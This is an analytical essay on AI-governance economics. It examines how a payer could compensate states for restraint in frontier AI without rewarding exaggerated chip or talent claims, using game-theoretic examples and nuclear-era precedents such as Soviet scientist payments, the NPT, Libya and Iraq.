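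The number of AI experts in a country depends on the definition. Scher and colleagues think a few hundred people worldwide may be critical to frontier development. They put the technical staff of the top companies at about 5,000, attendance at the main conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people with basic technical knowledge in the millions. A government that wanted to look strong would prefer one of the broader definitions.

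### The payments to Soviet weapons scientists

Governments have paid for talent before. When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States feared that Soviet weapons scientists would sell their knowledge to countries such as Iran and North Korea. In 1994 the US Department of Energy started a programme that supplemented the scientists' salaries in return for civilian work. The department said it had spent $309 million to engage 16,700 weapons scientists, according to Physics Today's *DOE aid to Russian weapons scientists said to abet Iran*.

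Many of those scientists had never worked on weapons. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, examined 97 projects with complete payment records. Of the 6,453 people paid, 54% claimed no weapons experience, and this group received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid. The auditors did not choose the projects at random, so the proportion may have differed across the whole programme.

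These people stated on their forms that they had no weapons experience, and the programme paid them anyway. Officials at 10 of the 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes that GAO interviewed said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists. Payments for AI talent could likewise end up helping a laboratory hire.

The department could do little to check those who did claim experience. Scientists declared their own status, their institute's director and ministry certified it, and Russia refused to provide their résumés. In one case, the department reviewed the backgrounds of 18 people for a project to develop straw-fired boilers in Ukraine. The project eventually paid 24 people, only five of whom were among those 18.

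Some of the money may still have achieved its purpose. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a 2005 conference paper, describes a survey of 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran. Scientists with Western grants were less likely to say so, while Russian grants made no difference. But the survey recorded only what scientists said they would do, and those who won Western grants may have been less interested in such work to begin with.

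Scientists can pass their knowledge abroad without leaving home. Parrish and Robinson (2000) wrote that weapons expertise was increasingly leaving the former Soviet Union through foreign specialists who trained at its institutes. In 1998, Russia had closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. AI researchers could teach foreign colleagues over a video call, and a payer that only checked where the researchers lived would not notice.

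### When bluffing turns into building

Under the chip formula, a state with a weak programme needs 80,000 more chips to pass it off as strong. Doing so is still worth 8 to the state. If the extra chips cost 5, the state gains 3 by buying them. If they cost 12, it would lose 4, so it does not buy them.

A state that buys chips to exaggerate its programme loses the purchase price minus whatever it earns by using, renting out or reselling them. At 2025 prices, 80,000 H100s would cost $2.5 billion. Under the MIRI draft, their owner could keep using them to run existing AI models and recover part of that. If the agreement required the chips to stay switched off, the owner would lose most of the money, because AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years. But a strong-programme state would also lose more, so it would want more than 10. Lenient terms therefore reduce the payment needed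 to buy restraint from honest states, but they also reduce the cost of building a programme in order to be paid.

A flat rate gives the state no reason to stop at 100,000 chips. If 80,000 extra chips cost 5 and bring in 8, another 80,000 at the same price add another 3 of profit, and a strong-programme state can do the same. The payer could cap the total payment, but cutting the rate would not solve the problem, because the strong-programme state would refuse anything below 1 per 10,000 chips. Audits would not help either, because every claim would be true, as with the factories' extra waste gas.

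Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, found a related effect in a model of war. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, and each secretly decides whether to arm before they negotiate. If arming costs 0.16 and improves the terms a state can expect by 0.22, whether or not its opponent has armed, the net gain is 0.06 before counting the risk of war. If both have armed, they fight, which costs each of them 0.1. The expected cost of war cancels the net gain when the opponent has a 60% chance of arming. In equilibrium, each state therefore arms with a probability of 60%, and the chance of war is 36%.

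Now suppose the two sides hold peace talks first, and the talks allow two armed states to settle one time in thirteen. This makes arming safer, so the probability that each state arms rises to 65%, which brings an armed state's risk of war back to 60%. The overall chance of war rises to 39%, even though the talks make war less likely between two states that have already armed. The effect appears when arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

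Compensation for restraint could encourage AI programmes in a similar way. A government that starts one risks ending up with an expensive data centre and a mediocre AI system. If it can sell its restraint instead, it loses less if the programme fails, and more governments may take the risk. The parallel is loose, because the model by Meirowitz and colleagues contains no payments and its states arm in secret. They leave open whether inspections would lead to more arming or less.

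They do find a form of mediation that avoids the problem. Each side privately tells a mediator how strong it is, and the mediator proposes a settlement that sometimes keeps a strong state from learning that its opponent is weak. The strong state then accepts less, which reduces the reward for being strong or pretending to be. A payer with a published rate per chip can't do this, because every government can work out in advance what a bigger programme would earn.

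### Counting only what existed on a past date

As with other baselines, the payer could remove the incentive to build by counting only the chips a state owned before it had reason to expect payment.

To apply a past date, the payer needs records from that time. A serial number may show when a chip was made, which rules out newer chips, but a state can buy older ones second-hand. The payer would also need invoices, customs records or data-centre logs that show who owned each chip on that date. Belfield proposes giving advanced chips unique identifiers and tracing their chain of custody, with random audits. That would help only with dates after the tracking began. The MIRI register would start too late, because states would compile it after negotiating the agreement.

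The weapons-scientist programme had a rule of this kind, which required at least 60% of the people on each project to have had relevant weapons experience before 1991. GAO found that 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Staff at some of the American laboratories thought the minimum was 50% or 55%, and one representative did not know there was a minimum. A date of birth is about as good a record as a payer could hope for, because people cannot change it to qualify. Yet 972 of the people paid were born in 1970 or later, too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

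Basing payments on what states had at a past date also underpays those whose programmes have since grown for reasons unrelated to the payments. If a state's stock of chips grew 2.6-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's figure for computing capacity, a date two years ago would exclude about 85% of its current stock. The payer could compensate by offering more per chip. This would pay the right amount to a state that had grown at the average rate, too much to one that had not grown, and too little to one that had only just begun a serious programme.

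The payer would have to keep to the date as well. If it later let in new members and counted what they owned at that point, other governments would start building for the next round.

### What an audit has to threaten

Inspectors with a register and free access could easily expose a false claim about chips. Suppose a state registers 100,000 chips but has only 20,000. If inspectors pick ten serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that all ten are there is about one in ten million. Even if only a tenth of the registered chips were missing, 50 checks would find at least one missing more than 99% of the time. To avoid being caught, the state would have to borrow chips with the right serial numbers or keep inspectors from choosing which ones to see.

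Claims about talent and old training runs are harder to check, so bluffs about them are more likely to succeed. The penalty needed to deter a bluff depends on the chance of exposure, as it does with the threat of a breach in relations. If audits expose one false claim in five, a state whose bluff is worth 8 gains 8 four times out of five, so it must lose at least 32 when caught to deter it. If audits expose one in two, a loss of 8 is enough.

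When auditors make mistakes, heavy penalties also deter honest states. Suppose auditors wrongly reject one honest claim in twenty, and a state they reject pays the penalty but keeps its programme. A state with a strong programme would no longer accept 10, because it would risk the penalty for no profit. The payer would have to offer more, which would make bluffing more attractive and require an even larger penalty. If audits expose one bluff in five, the price settles at about 12.1 and the penalty at about 41. If they expose one in two, theGures are about 10.4 and 8.4, so better audits save the payer money even when nobody bluffs.

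More layers of review do not necessarily produce better audits. The Department of Energy put its projects through eight to ten stages of review, but several laboratories told GAO that they lacked the time or means to verify credentials and thought this was the department's job. The department usually checked only the main scientists and a few of their colleagues.

A payer can rarely fine another government, so a bluffer has little to lose if the only penalty is not being paid. Paying in instalments helps somewhat. Suppose the payer offers 2 a year for five years, and holding back costs a state with a weak programme 0.4 a year. An audit before each payment has a one in five chance of exposing a bluff, which ends all further payments. The state can still expect to gain about 4 by bluffing, half what it would gain from a lump sum with no audits, so it bluffs. Instalments alone would deter it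 only if each audit caught at least four bluffs in five.

The payer could instead place the full 10 in escrow with an independent agency, which would release it after five clean audits. A bluffer would then have about a one-in-three chance of collecting, and an expected gain of 1.9. Bluffing would no longer be worthwhile if the state also had to put up a deposit of about 3, forfeited if it was caught. The deposit can be far smaller than the penalty of 32 because the state faces five audits instead of one. This calculation assumes that each audit has an independent chance of detecting the bluff. If inspectors miss something in the first year because they are looking in the wrong place, they may well miss it in the next four.

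Escrow would reassure a state that feared the payer might not pay, as North Korea had reason to after oil deliveries to it arrived late. But an honest state would have to give up its programme for five years before it received any money, and a poor one might not be able to afford the deposit. Slow checks can delay even small payments. Scientists in the American programme regularly waited three months to a year to be paid for finished work.

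### Chips that can do more each year

A payment for a fixed number of chips becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts the factor at about 3.5. The estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much faster rate, and its author expects the computing power needed to match existing models to fall roughly 20-fold over the next year.

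The difference matters a lot to a payer. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. If it improves 20-fold each year, the model would take only 250 in two years. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips fairly easily. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that those below 100 might be quite hard to find.

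A state with few chips may gain less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, efficiency could have improved only 20-fold in ten years, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. But those runs are a million times smaller than the smallest run the MIRI draft would monitor, so the finding is weak evidence about a state with a few thousand chips.

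The payer could adjust the formula by paying for effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains as computing power multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The two sides would then have to agree on the gain. After a year, a state could argue that efficiency had risen by a factor of 20 and the payer by a factor of 3, and the payments would differ almost sevenfold. The state could therefore exaggerate the value of its programme again, even if it reported its chips accurately.

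Whether the payment should rise at all depends on what the payer fears. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so a state with a fixed stock of chips falls further behind the leaders even as it can do more with them. Each year, that stock gives a payer less to fear if it worries about being overtaken, but more if it worries about any state reaching a dangerous level of capability.

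### What the formula leaves out

A state that is paid to leave its chips idle can have its engineers work on better algorithms, and could pay them from the compensation. It could also rent computing power abroad. Even with the MIRI draft's limits on research, a payer would find it much harder to price research that a state has not done than chips in a sealed building. Tying payments to more indicators would close some of these gaps, but each one would give the state another figure to inflate. Undeclared chips are a separate problem for inspectors to solve.

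The formula also pays nothing to a state that has money, electricity and a cleared site but hardly any chips, although on Spaniel's argument its restraint could be worth buying before it builds. If the payer refuses to pay, the state has more reason to build, either to qualify for payment or because it has no payment to lose. If the payer makes an exception because of the state's plans, the payer is again paying for claims.

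A small yearly payment for leaving the site empty would avoid some of this, since satellites could confirm that nobody was building there. But every government with an empty site and a plan could ask for the same payment, and the payer would again have to decide which of them would otherwise have built anything.

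## Would paying every state on the same terms remove the reason to bluff?

A payer could give the same benefit to every state that accepts restraint, without trying to judge its AI programme. A government that exaggerated its programme would then get no more than if it had told the truth. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen warns that states expecting American rewards for slowing down may first speed up their programmes to gain bargaining power. They would have much less reason to do that if a big programme earned no more than a small one.

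Harstad (2007), in *Harmonization and Side Payments in Political Cooperation*, studied two countries or regions that negotiate over a shared problem, each with private information. Allowing different policies for each, or payments between them, suits local conditions better but also creates conflict, which delays a deal. The AI programmes would keep running in the meantime.

### What the same terms cost

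If every state gets the same terms, the benefit has to be large enough to bring in the state with the highest cost of complying, so every other member gets more than it needed to join. Thompson and Verdier call this drawback the "member surplus" in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*.

In the ten-state example, with six strong programmes and four weak ones, offering equal terms means paying every state 10 in cash. The payer still gains only 8, because this is the same offer it made when it could not tell true claims from false ones. The only change is that states with weak programmes no longer have to lie to get the money.

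The payer does far better by offering a benefit that is worth more to the recipient than it costs to provide. Suppose access to the payer's AI models is worth 10 to each state, and extending it to one more state costs 1. The payer then spends 10 in total on restraint worth 108 and gains 98. If it paid reservation prices in cash instead, it would gain only 40, even if it knew every state's type.

The result depends on how much states with strong programmes value the access, because the payer has to make up any shortfall in cash and give every state the same amount.

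| Offer to each state | Total cost | Payer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in cash | 100 | 8 |
| Access worth 10 | 10 | 98 |
| Access worth 6, plus 4 in cash | 50 | 58 |
| Access worth 3, plus 7 in cash | 80 | 28 |

If the payer offers only access, it no longer has to worry about attracting too many weak programmes, because each extra one brings restraint worth 3 and costs 1. If the payer adds 4 in cash, each weak programme costs 5 and the payer loses 2 on it.

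States with no programme to give up would still be a burden on the payer. If 180 of them joined, the payer would lose 82 unless it could extend access for less than about 0.57 each. Many would use little of that access. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) say in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems.

### Which benefits are cheap to share

Medical results are the cheapest form of payment, because sending the design of a new drug to a hundred countries costs little more than sending it to one. But withholding the design from states that refused restraint would be difficult and cruel. Tools for making AI systems safer are also cheap to copy, but a payer that fears accidents wants everyone to have them, so it would hurt itself by withholding them as a punishment.

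Access to models is easier to withhold, but it costs more than the other two because someone has to supply computing power each time a person uses the model. In the example, uniform access would still do better than cash payments based on perfect knowledge as long as it cost less than 6.8 per state.

Access also brings security risks. Recipients could misuse the technology, and Justen notes that sharing it could give thieves more ways to reach a model's weights. He lists several precautions. The payer could share models one to three generations old, or ones built for a narrow purpose such as healthcare. It could also monitor use, filter the answers, limit the speed, or keep the power to cut a recipient off.

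Most of these precautions also reduce the value of the access. If a state with a strong programme thinks there is a 30% chance of losing access worth 10, it values the offer at 7 and turns it down. An older model may be little better than one the state could download for free.

Justen thinks benefits may not be enough for a state that gives up a serious programme. He distinguishes benefit-sharing from power-sharing, which could include handing over model weights or giving another government a veto over how the leading systems are used. Without power-sharing, China might fear that the United States would break its promises once it alone had a powerful new technology. But a payer could hardly offer power-sharing to every state that signed, because spreading model weights around the world would create much of the danger it was paying to avoid.

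### Common terms under the nuclear treaty

The closest precedent for uniform terms is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) describes it as a contract in which the nuclear powers buy other states' promises not to build the bomb. In return, members could use civilian technology derived from nuclear explosions at production cost, with no charge for research. States outside the treaty risked losing access to nuclear fuel and equipment.

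Verdier thinks countries such as Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco would have joined for much less than the treaty gave them. Sweden was a harder case, because its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that it could develop nuclear weapons quickly and easily, and it kept a weapons programme until 1972. If each state had negotiated its own terms, Erlander's remark would have given Sweden a strong opening position. Yet Verdier lists Sweden among the countries that gave up the nuclear option on the treaty's terms alone.

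Erlander had also said that Sweden's decision depended on whether West Germany got the bomb. Part of what Sweden gained from the treaty was therefore other countries' restraint, which benefits every member at no extra cost to the payer. States that give up frontier AI would benefit in a similar way if they worry about their neighbours' programmes.

The treaty's experience with shared technology is more troubling. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972. They found that states that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and processing of reactor fuel) were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. They had expected this because such help makes a weapons programme cheaper. States that already wanted weapons might also have been more likely to ask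 for such help.

Others dispute that civilian nuclear help is so dangerous. Hymans (2011) argues that it may often seriously hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes much of that rarity to governments that feared the spread of weapons and intervened to prevent it. On that view, a payer could share AI safely only if it kept monitoring recipients. Brown and Kaplow's result is a reason to share finished applications before chips or training methods, because chips and training methods are more like fuel-cycle help in the nuclear case.

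### Separate deals for Ukraine, Libya and others

Many states joined the treaty only after the superpowers added something specific to them. Verdier recounts that when South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have extracted plutonium for a bomb, the United States threatened to stop supplying an American reactor under construction there and promised to keep its troops in the country. South Korea dropped the purchase.

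Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for security assurances, American help with dismantling, and reactor fuel to make up for the uranium in them. Verdier credits American mediation and money with bringing Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan into the treaty. Everyone knew the warheads existed, but the two sides could still argue about what they were worth to a government that could not launch them.

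In December 2003 Libya agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes after secret talks with Britain and the United States. Washington lifted most of its sanctions the following year. Libya had bought equipment for enriching uranium but was still a long way from building a bomb. It is hard to tell how much of what Libya gained was in return for nuclear restraint, because the same reconciliation covered terrorism and the Lockerbie airliner bombing.

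Both bargains later became warnings to other governments considering similar deals. Rebels backed by NATO air strikes overthrew Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, in 2011, and Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. A government that remembers these events may demand more for giving up something it could not quickly rebuild.

### When one state matters more than the rest

The case for separate deals is strongest when one state's reservation price is far above the others'. Suppose an eleventh state joins the original ten. Its restraint is worth 100 to the payer, but it would not accept less than 40. Under uniform terms, the payer would have to give every state 30 in cash on top of access worth 10, spending 341 for restraint worth 208. If it gives every state access but pays the extra 30 only to the eleventh, it spends 41 and gains 167, compared with a gain of 98 if it leaves the eleventh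 state out.

Thompson and Verdier recommend a similar mixture. They assume that most states have moderate costs of complying and a few have very high ones. They argue that the founders of an agreement should offer a single contract to states with lower costs, since negotiating separately with each would cost more than it saved. The founders should then make extra deals with states whose costs are higher, and leave out those that would cost too much. In the nuclear case, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For AI, the most expensive states to include could be the United States and China, whose restraint matters most.

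Separate deals save money in this theory because the payer gives each state only what it needs. The payer must therefore know what each state needs, and Verdier openly assumes that it does. If it doesn't, the supplement gives states a reason to bluff again. If two of the strong-programme states also persuaded the payer that they needed an extra 30, the payer's gain would fall from 167 to 107. If a third did the same, the gain would fall to 77, and the payer would have done better to leave the big state out.

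### A promise not to pay the next state more

Other states also learn from each separate deal what they might ask for. The January 1994 agreement provided for compensation to Belarus and Kazakhstan, as well as Ukraine, for the uranium in warheads on their territory. That was fair, but a payer facing dozens of claimants could not afford to keep extending its most generous terms.

Under a most-favoured-nation clause, anyone who signs early also gets any better terms the payer later gives someone else. Spier (2003), in *The Use of Most-Favored-Nation Clauses in Settlement of Litigation*, explains how this can strengthen the payer's position. In 2000 five record companies were suing the music service MP3.com. Four settled for a reported $20 million each, with a promise of better terms if another company got them. Universal, the fifth, refused and later obtained a $50 million judgment. The others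 got nothing more, because the clause covered only settlements.

In Spier's model, a defendant faces many plaintiffs, and only they know how strong their cases are. Those with weak cases turn down the first offer because they expect a better one just before the trial. The clause makes a better offer too expensive for the defendant, so these plaintiffs settle at once.

Suppose nine states have accepted 10 each for restraint and the tenth, which has a strong programme, asks for 13. The payer would normally agree, because the tenth state's restraint is worth 16 to it, leaving a gain of 3. But if a clause guarantees every state the same terms, the payer would also owe the other nine 3 more each, or 27 in total. It would therefore refuse, and a state that can foresee this has no reason to ask.

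But if the tenth state really needs 13, the clause prevents a worthwhile deal. Spier finds that such clauses can increase or reduce the number of cases that go to trial. If larger claims are rarer than smaller ones around the point where plaintiffs start to refuse, the defendant offers less under the clause, and more cases go to trial. AI programmes probably fit that pattern, because few states have strong ones. The clause might save the payer money but leave more of the dangerous programmes running.

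Early signers may want the clause for their own reasons. Daughety and Reinganum (2002), in *Exploiting Future Settlements*, show that a claimant who bargains only once can use such a clause to influence later bargains in which the claimant takes no part. These signers would watch for hidden payments. A payer could disguise a supplement as a loan or a chip licence, much as Washington insisted that its food for North Korea was humanitarian aid. The clause would have to cover such favours to be of much use.

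### Supplements by rule, and clubs

A payer could keep the clause and still pay the big state more by publishing a rule for supplements that applied to every state. For example, any state that idled a million audited chips might receive an extra 30. A state that fell short could not complain of unequal treatment, but it could buy more chips to qualify. Any payment formula based on equipment has this weakness.

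American policy on chip exports has moved between general rules and separate deals. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration divided the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. In May 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the Trump administration intended to replace the rule, and described the leverage this could create for deals with individual countries. A government gains under fixed groups by meeting the conditions for a better group, but when it negotiates alone, it gains by looking like an important customer or a possible rival.

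The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends both shared access and separate deals. It wants the United States to support access to useful AI applications, partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing. It also recommends partnerships designed for particular countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

A club makes uniform terms cheaper by excluding states that refuse them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023), reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), proposes an international body to certify whether each country meets common safety standards. Members could refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a coalition led by the United States and its democratic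 allies. Justen describes its members as regulating AI at home, preventing the spread of harmful capabilities, and sharing benefits to "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". Both proposals deal mainly with safety rules, but a payer could use the same structure to buy restraint.

If exclusion left each outsider 4 worse off, a state with a strong programme would join for 6 instead of 10. The payer could then offer every state 6 in cash and gain 48, compared with 8 before. A state with a weak programme would join without payment, but it would still get the 6.

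Exclusion from the nuclear treaty was a weak penalty at first, because countries outside it could still buy nuclear materials if they accepted inspections of the plants that used them. The United States and the Soviet Union then demanded that these countries accept the same full inspections as members. Verdier notes that they could do this because they controlled almost all the supply of nuclear fuel until 1977. The United States has a similar hold over advanced chips, but exclusion would be a weaker threat to a country that could make its own or buy them from China.

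Rivals sometimes join the same diplomatic framework. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined an American-led one on AI within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. Neither had to give up frontier AI to join, so this is weak evidence of what restraint would cost.

### Bluffing by staying out

Uniform terms do not stop a state from claiming that the common benefit is too small. While governments are still negotiating the benefit, they all gain if the payer overestimates the highest reservation price among them. This is a particular problem when the benefit is money, because the payer can always add a little more. If the benefit is access to the payer's models, there is less left to negotiate once the payer has offered full access.

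A single state has little power to raise the terms for everyone. If a strong-programme state refused access worth 10 and the payer accepted the refusal, the payer would lose 15, which is the 16 that the state's restraint is worth minus the 1 saved on access. The payer would therefore add at most 1.5 for each of the ten states to prevent that loss. But if all six strong-programme states held out together, the payer would stand to lose 90 and would be willing to add up to 9 for each of the ten. A bloc of states with similar programmes is therefore a more serious problem for uniform terms than one state holding out alone.

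Waiting can show which states are bluffing. In *Uniform or Different Policies* (2004), an earlier version of Harstad's work, a country signals its reluctance to join by delaying. Suppose the costs and benefits in the AI example are spread evenly over five years. A weak-programme state that stays out loses 1.6 a year, while a strong-programme state loses nothing because the access only covers its costs. The weak state would wait at most seven or eight months for a supplement of 1. In the lawsuits Spier studies, by contrast, delay costs every claimant the same, so it does not distinguish strong cases from weak ones.

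While it waits, the payer also loses 3 a year for each strong programme that keeps running. If it ends the wait by offering more to a state that refused, other states learn that refusing brings a better offer. A state close to the frontier can hold out longest, and it may be using the time to build.

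## How does a state that inflates its programme for payment also hide it from inspectors?

A government has reason to exaggerate its AI programme while it bargains over payment for restraint, and to understate it once it must give something up. It might tell the payer that it has 100,000 advanced chips, then show the inspectors 20,000.

### The drawbacks of looking strong

A state that claims a bigger programme can be paid more, but the payer will also want to inspect more sites and see more equipment dismantled. Countries that sell chips may tighten their export controls, and rivals may also react. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what other governments might do if they feared that powerful AI would let the United States threaten their survival. These governments might attack first, or take more risks with their own AI to keep pace. Patell and Guest note that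 researchers disagree widely about how likely such an attack is.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world where countries slow each other's AI development by threatening sabotage. This arrangement is stable only if they can see much of each other's projects. In that world, a state that announced an imaginary project could provoke sabotage.

Economists call such opposing pulls countervailing incentives (Lewis and Sappington, *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, 1989). Someone with private information may be tempted to overstate or understate it, depending on the facts. Suppose a payer pays a state 1 unit for every 10,000 chips it claims to have, and the drawbacks of looking strong grow faster than the claim.

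| Chips claimed | Payment | Cost of looking strong | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If nobody checks, a state's best claim is 50,000 chips, however many it has. A state with 20,000 exaggerates, and a state with 100,000 hides half of them. The smaller state gains only 0.9 by lying, compared with 8 if looking strong had no downside. But the payer hears the same number from both states and can't tell them apart.

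### One declaration for payment and inspection

A state has an incentive to overstate its chips for payment and understate them for inspection. A payer can make better use of these opposing incentives by basing payment and inspection on the same binding declaration. If the officials who pay and the officials who inspect use separate figures, a state with 60,000 chips can tell the payers it has 100,000 and the inspectors it has 20,000. It then collects a payment of 10, gives up 20,000 chips and keeps 40,000.

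If the state makes a single declaration, it must hand over every chip it wants to be paid for. Suppose it has 60,000 chips. If it declares 100,000, it has to find another 40,000. If it declares 20,000, it loses 4 in payment. Either way it is worse off, and the payer can try to set a price at which the state does best by declaring accurately.

A state can truthfully declare part of its programme and hide the rest. If it had 60,000 chips, it might surrender the 40,000 in known data centres and not declare the other 20,000. North Korea did something similar when it sold halts to its work at Yongbyon while continuing other nuclear work.

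A state can also sell its old equipment and keep the new. Suppose a new chip costs 1, an old one costs 0.5, and the payer gives the same amount for either. If the state won't sell a new chip for less than 0.96, the payer has to offer at least that much, and anyone can then buy old chips for 0.5 and hand them in at a profit. So unless the payer prices chips by performance, it will mostly collect old ones, which matter least.

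### What price would bring the chips in?

Even for identical chips, the payer can set the price too high or too low. If the price per surrendered chip is higher than the cost of buying one, states will buy chips just to sell them to the payer. The price must therefore be no higher than that cost.

The lower limit comes from what a state could gain by keeping a chip secretly. Let s be the worth of a secret chip once other states have stopped. This may be well above c, because a state that carries on alone can get ahead in a way that it couldn't in an open race. Let d be the chance that inspectors find the chip. If they do, the state loses the chip and pays a penalty F. On average, keeping the chip is worth (1 − d)s − dF, and the state will surrender it only for at least that much. A workable price therefore has to satisfy

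(1 − d)s − dF ≤ p ≤ c.

Suppose a chip costs 1 to buy, a secret one is worth 1.8, and the penalty is 1.

| Chance of detection | Least the state will accept | Workable prices |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 1.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.24 | None |
| 30% | 0.7 × 1.8 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.96 | 0.96 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 1.8 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 |

No price works unless the payer has at least about a 29% chance of detecting secret chips. Below that, an offer high enough to bring in the state's existing chips is also high enough to make it buy more. At 30%, only a very narrow range of prices works. If better algorithms then raised the value of a secret chip from 1.8 to 1.9, the least the state would accept would rise to 1.03, and no price would work.

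A bigger penalty can make up for weaker inspection. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty would have to be 2.2 instead of 1. The payer could create a bigger penalty by withholding payment for all the surrendered chips until the inspections were over. Suppose a state has 100 chips, the price is 1 per chip, and there is no other penalty. If it hides 20 chips in one place, it can expect to gain 8.8 compared with selling them, but it has a 20% chance of losing the 80 it is owed for the rest. That is an expected loss of 16, so it does better to surrender all the chips. If it hides 50, the expected gain is 22 and the expected loss is only 10. Withholding payment therefore deters a small hoard better than a big one, although inspectors would have a better chance of finding the big one.

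If payment covers only chips that the state owned on a past cut-off date, newly bought chips earn nothing, so the upper limit on the payment no longer applies. With a 20% chance of detection, the payer could then offer 1.3 per eligible chip, provided that the restraint was worth that much to it. But a new chip that costs 1 would still be worth 1.24 to the state if hidden, so the state could sell its old chips and spend part of the money on replacements to keep in secret.

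The payer would therefore have to watch new chips more closely than old ones. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that this is feasible. In his view, tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold, because a small number of factories make nearly all advanced chips. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding a hidden new chip, the chip would be worth only 0.96 to the state, less than it cost.

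### Iraq's empty arsenal

A state that says it has nothing left also has to convince inspectors. Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War and had come close to building a nuclear one. For years after the war it hid most of its biological programme and parts of its nuclear programme from United Nations inspectors, who discovered them only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

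Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996, though it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. It continued to obstruct inspections. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing the weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but Iraq had been so good at hiding things that they did not expect to find any. The United States invaded in 2003, and Iraq turned out to have no such weapons.

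A state that exaggerates its AI programme could later struggle to prove that it has surrendered everything. If it claims 100,000 chips during the talks and then surrenders 60,000, inspectors may not know whether it has hidden the other 40,000 or never had them. The state could prove that it had hidden them only by producing them, and it may be unable to prove that they never existed.

Saddam's reasons for not proving that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction are in dispute. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) cites an account in which he told his inner circle that Iraq had none. He "flatly rejected" a suggestion that the regime remove all doubt, because he thought this would encourage his enemies to attack. On that reading, he wanted doubt about the weapons to deter an attack.

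Coe and Vaynman think Saddam feared the inspectors themselves. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved places like these.

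That pattern is fairly good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's explanation, since a leader who only wanted to create doubt could have blocked inspectors anywhere. They also cite research by Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for the popular theory that Iraq was trying to deter Iran. Still, Saddam could have feared both the inspectors and what his enemies would do if they were sure he was unarmed. Officials in Washington took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

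### Can doubt replace a weapon?

In Baliga and Sjöström's model of "deterrence by doubt", a weak state gains protection because nobody knows whether it is armed. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists three ways an unfinished nuclear programme can deter attack, and doubt is one of them.

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a small power decides whether to invest in advanced weapons, and the investment may fail. The small power then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. A big power decides whether to attack. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that wants to attack whether or not the small power is armed, or an opportunist that attacks only if the small power seems unlikely to be armed. There is also a small chance that the small power would do something very dangerous with its weapons, such as sharing them with terrorists.

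Suppose the big power has a 50% chance of being a dove, a 40% chance of being an opportunist and a 10% chance of being a hawk. An attack lowers the small power's payoff by 1 if it is unarmed and by 0.4 if it is armed. Investing lowers its payoff by 0.12 and works half the time.

If inspection always reveals the truth, an unarmed state faces a 50% chance of attack and an armed one only 10%. Successful investment reduces the state's expected loss from 0.5 to 0.04. The investment works half the time, so it saves 0.23 on average, which exceeds its cost of 0.12, and the small power invests.

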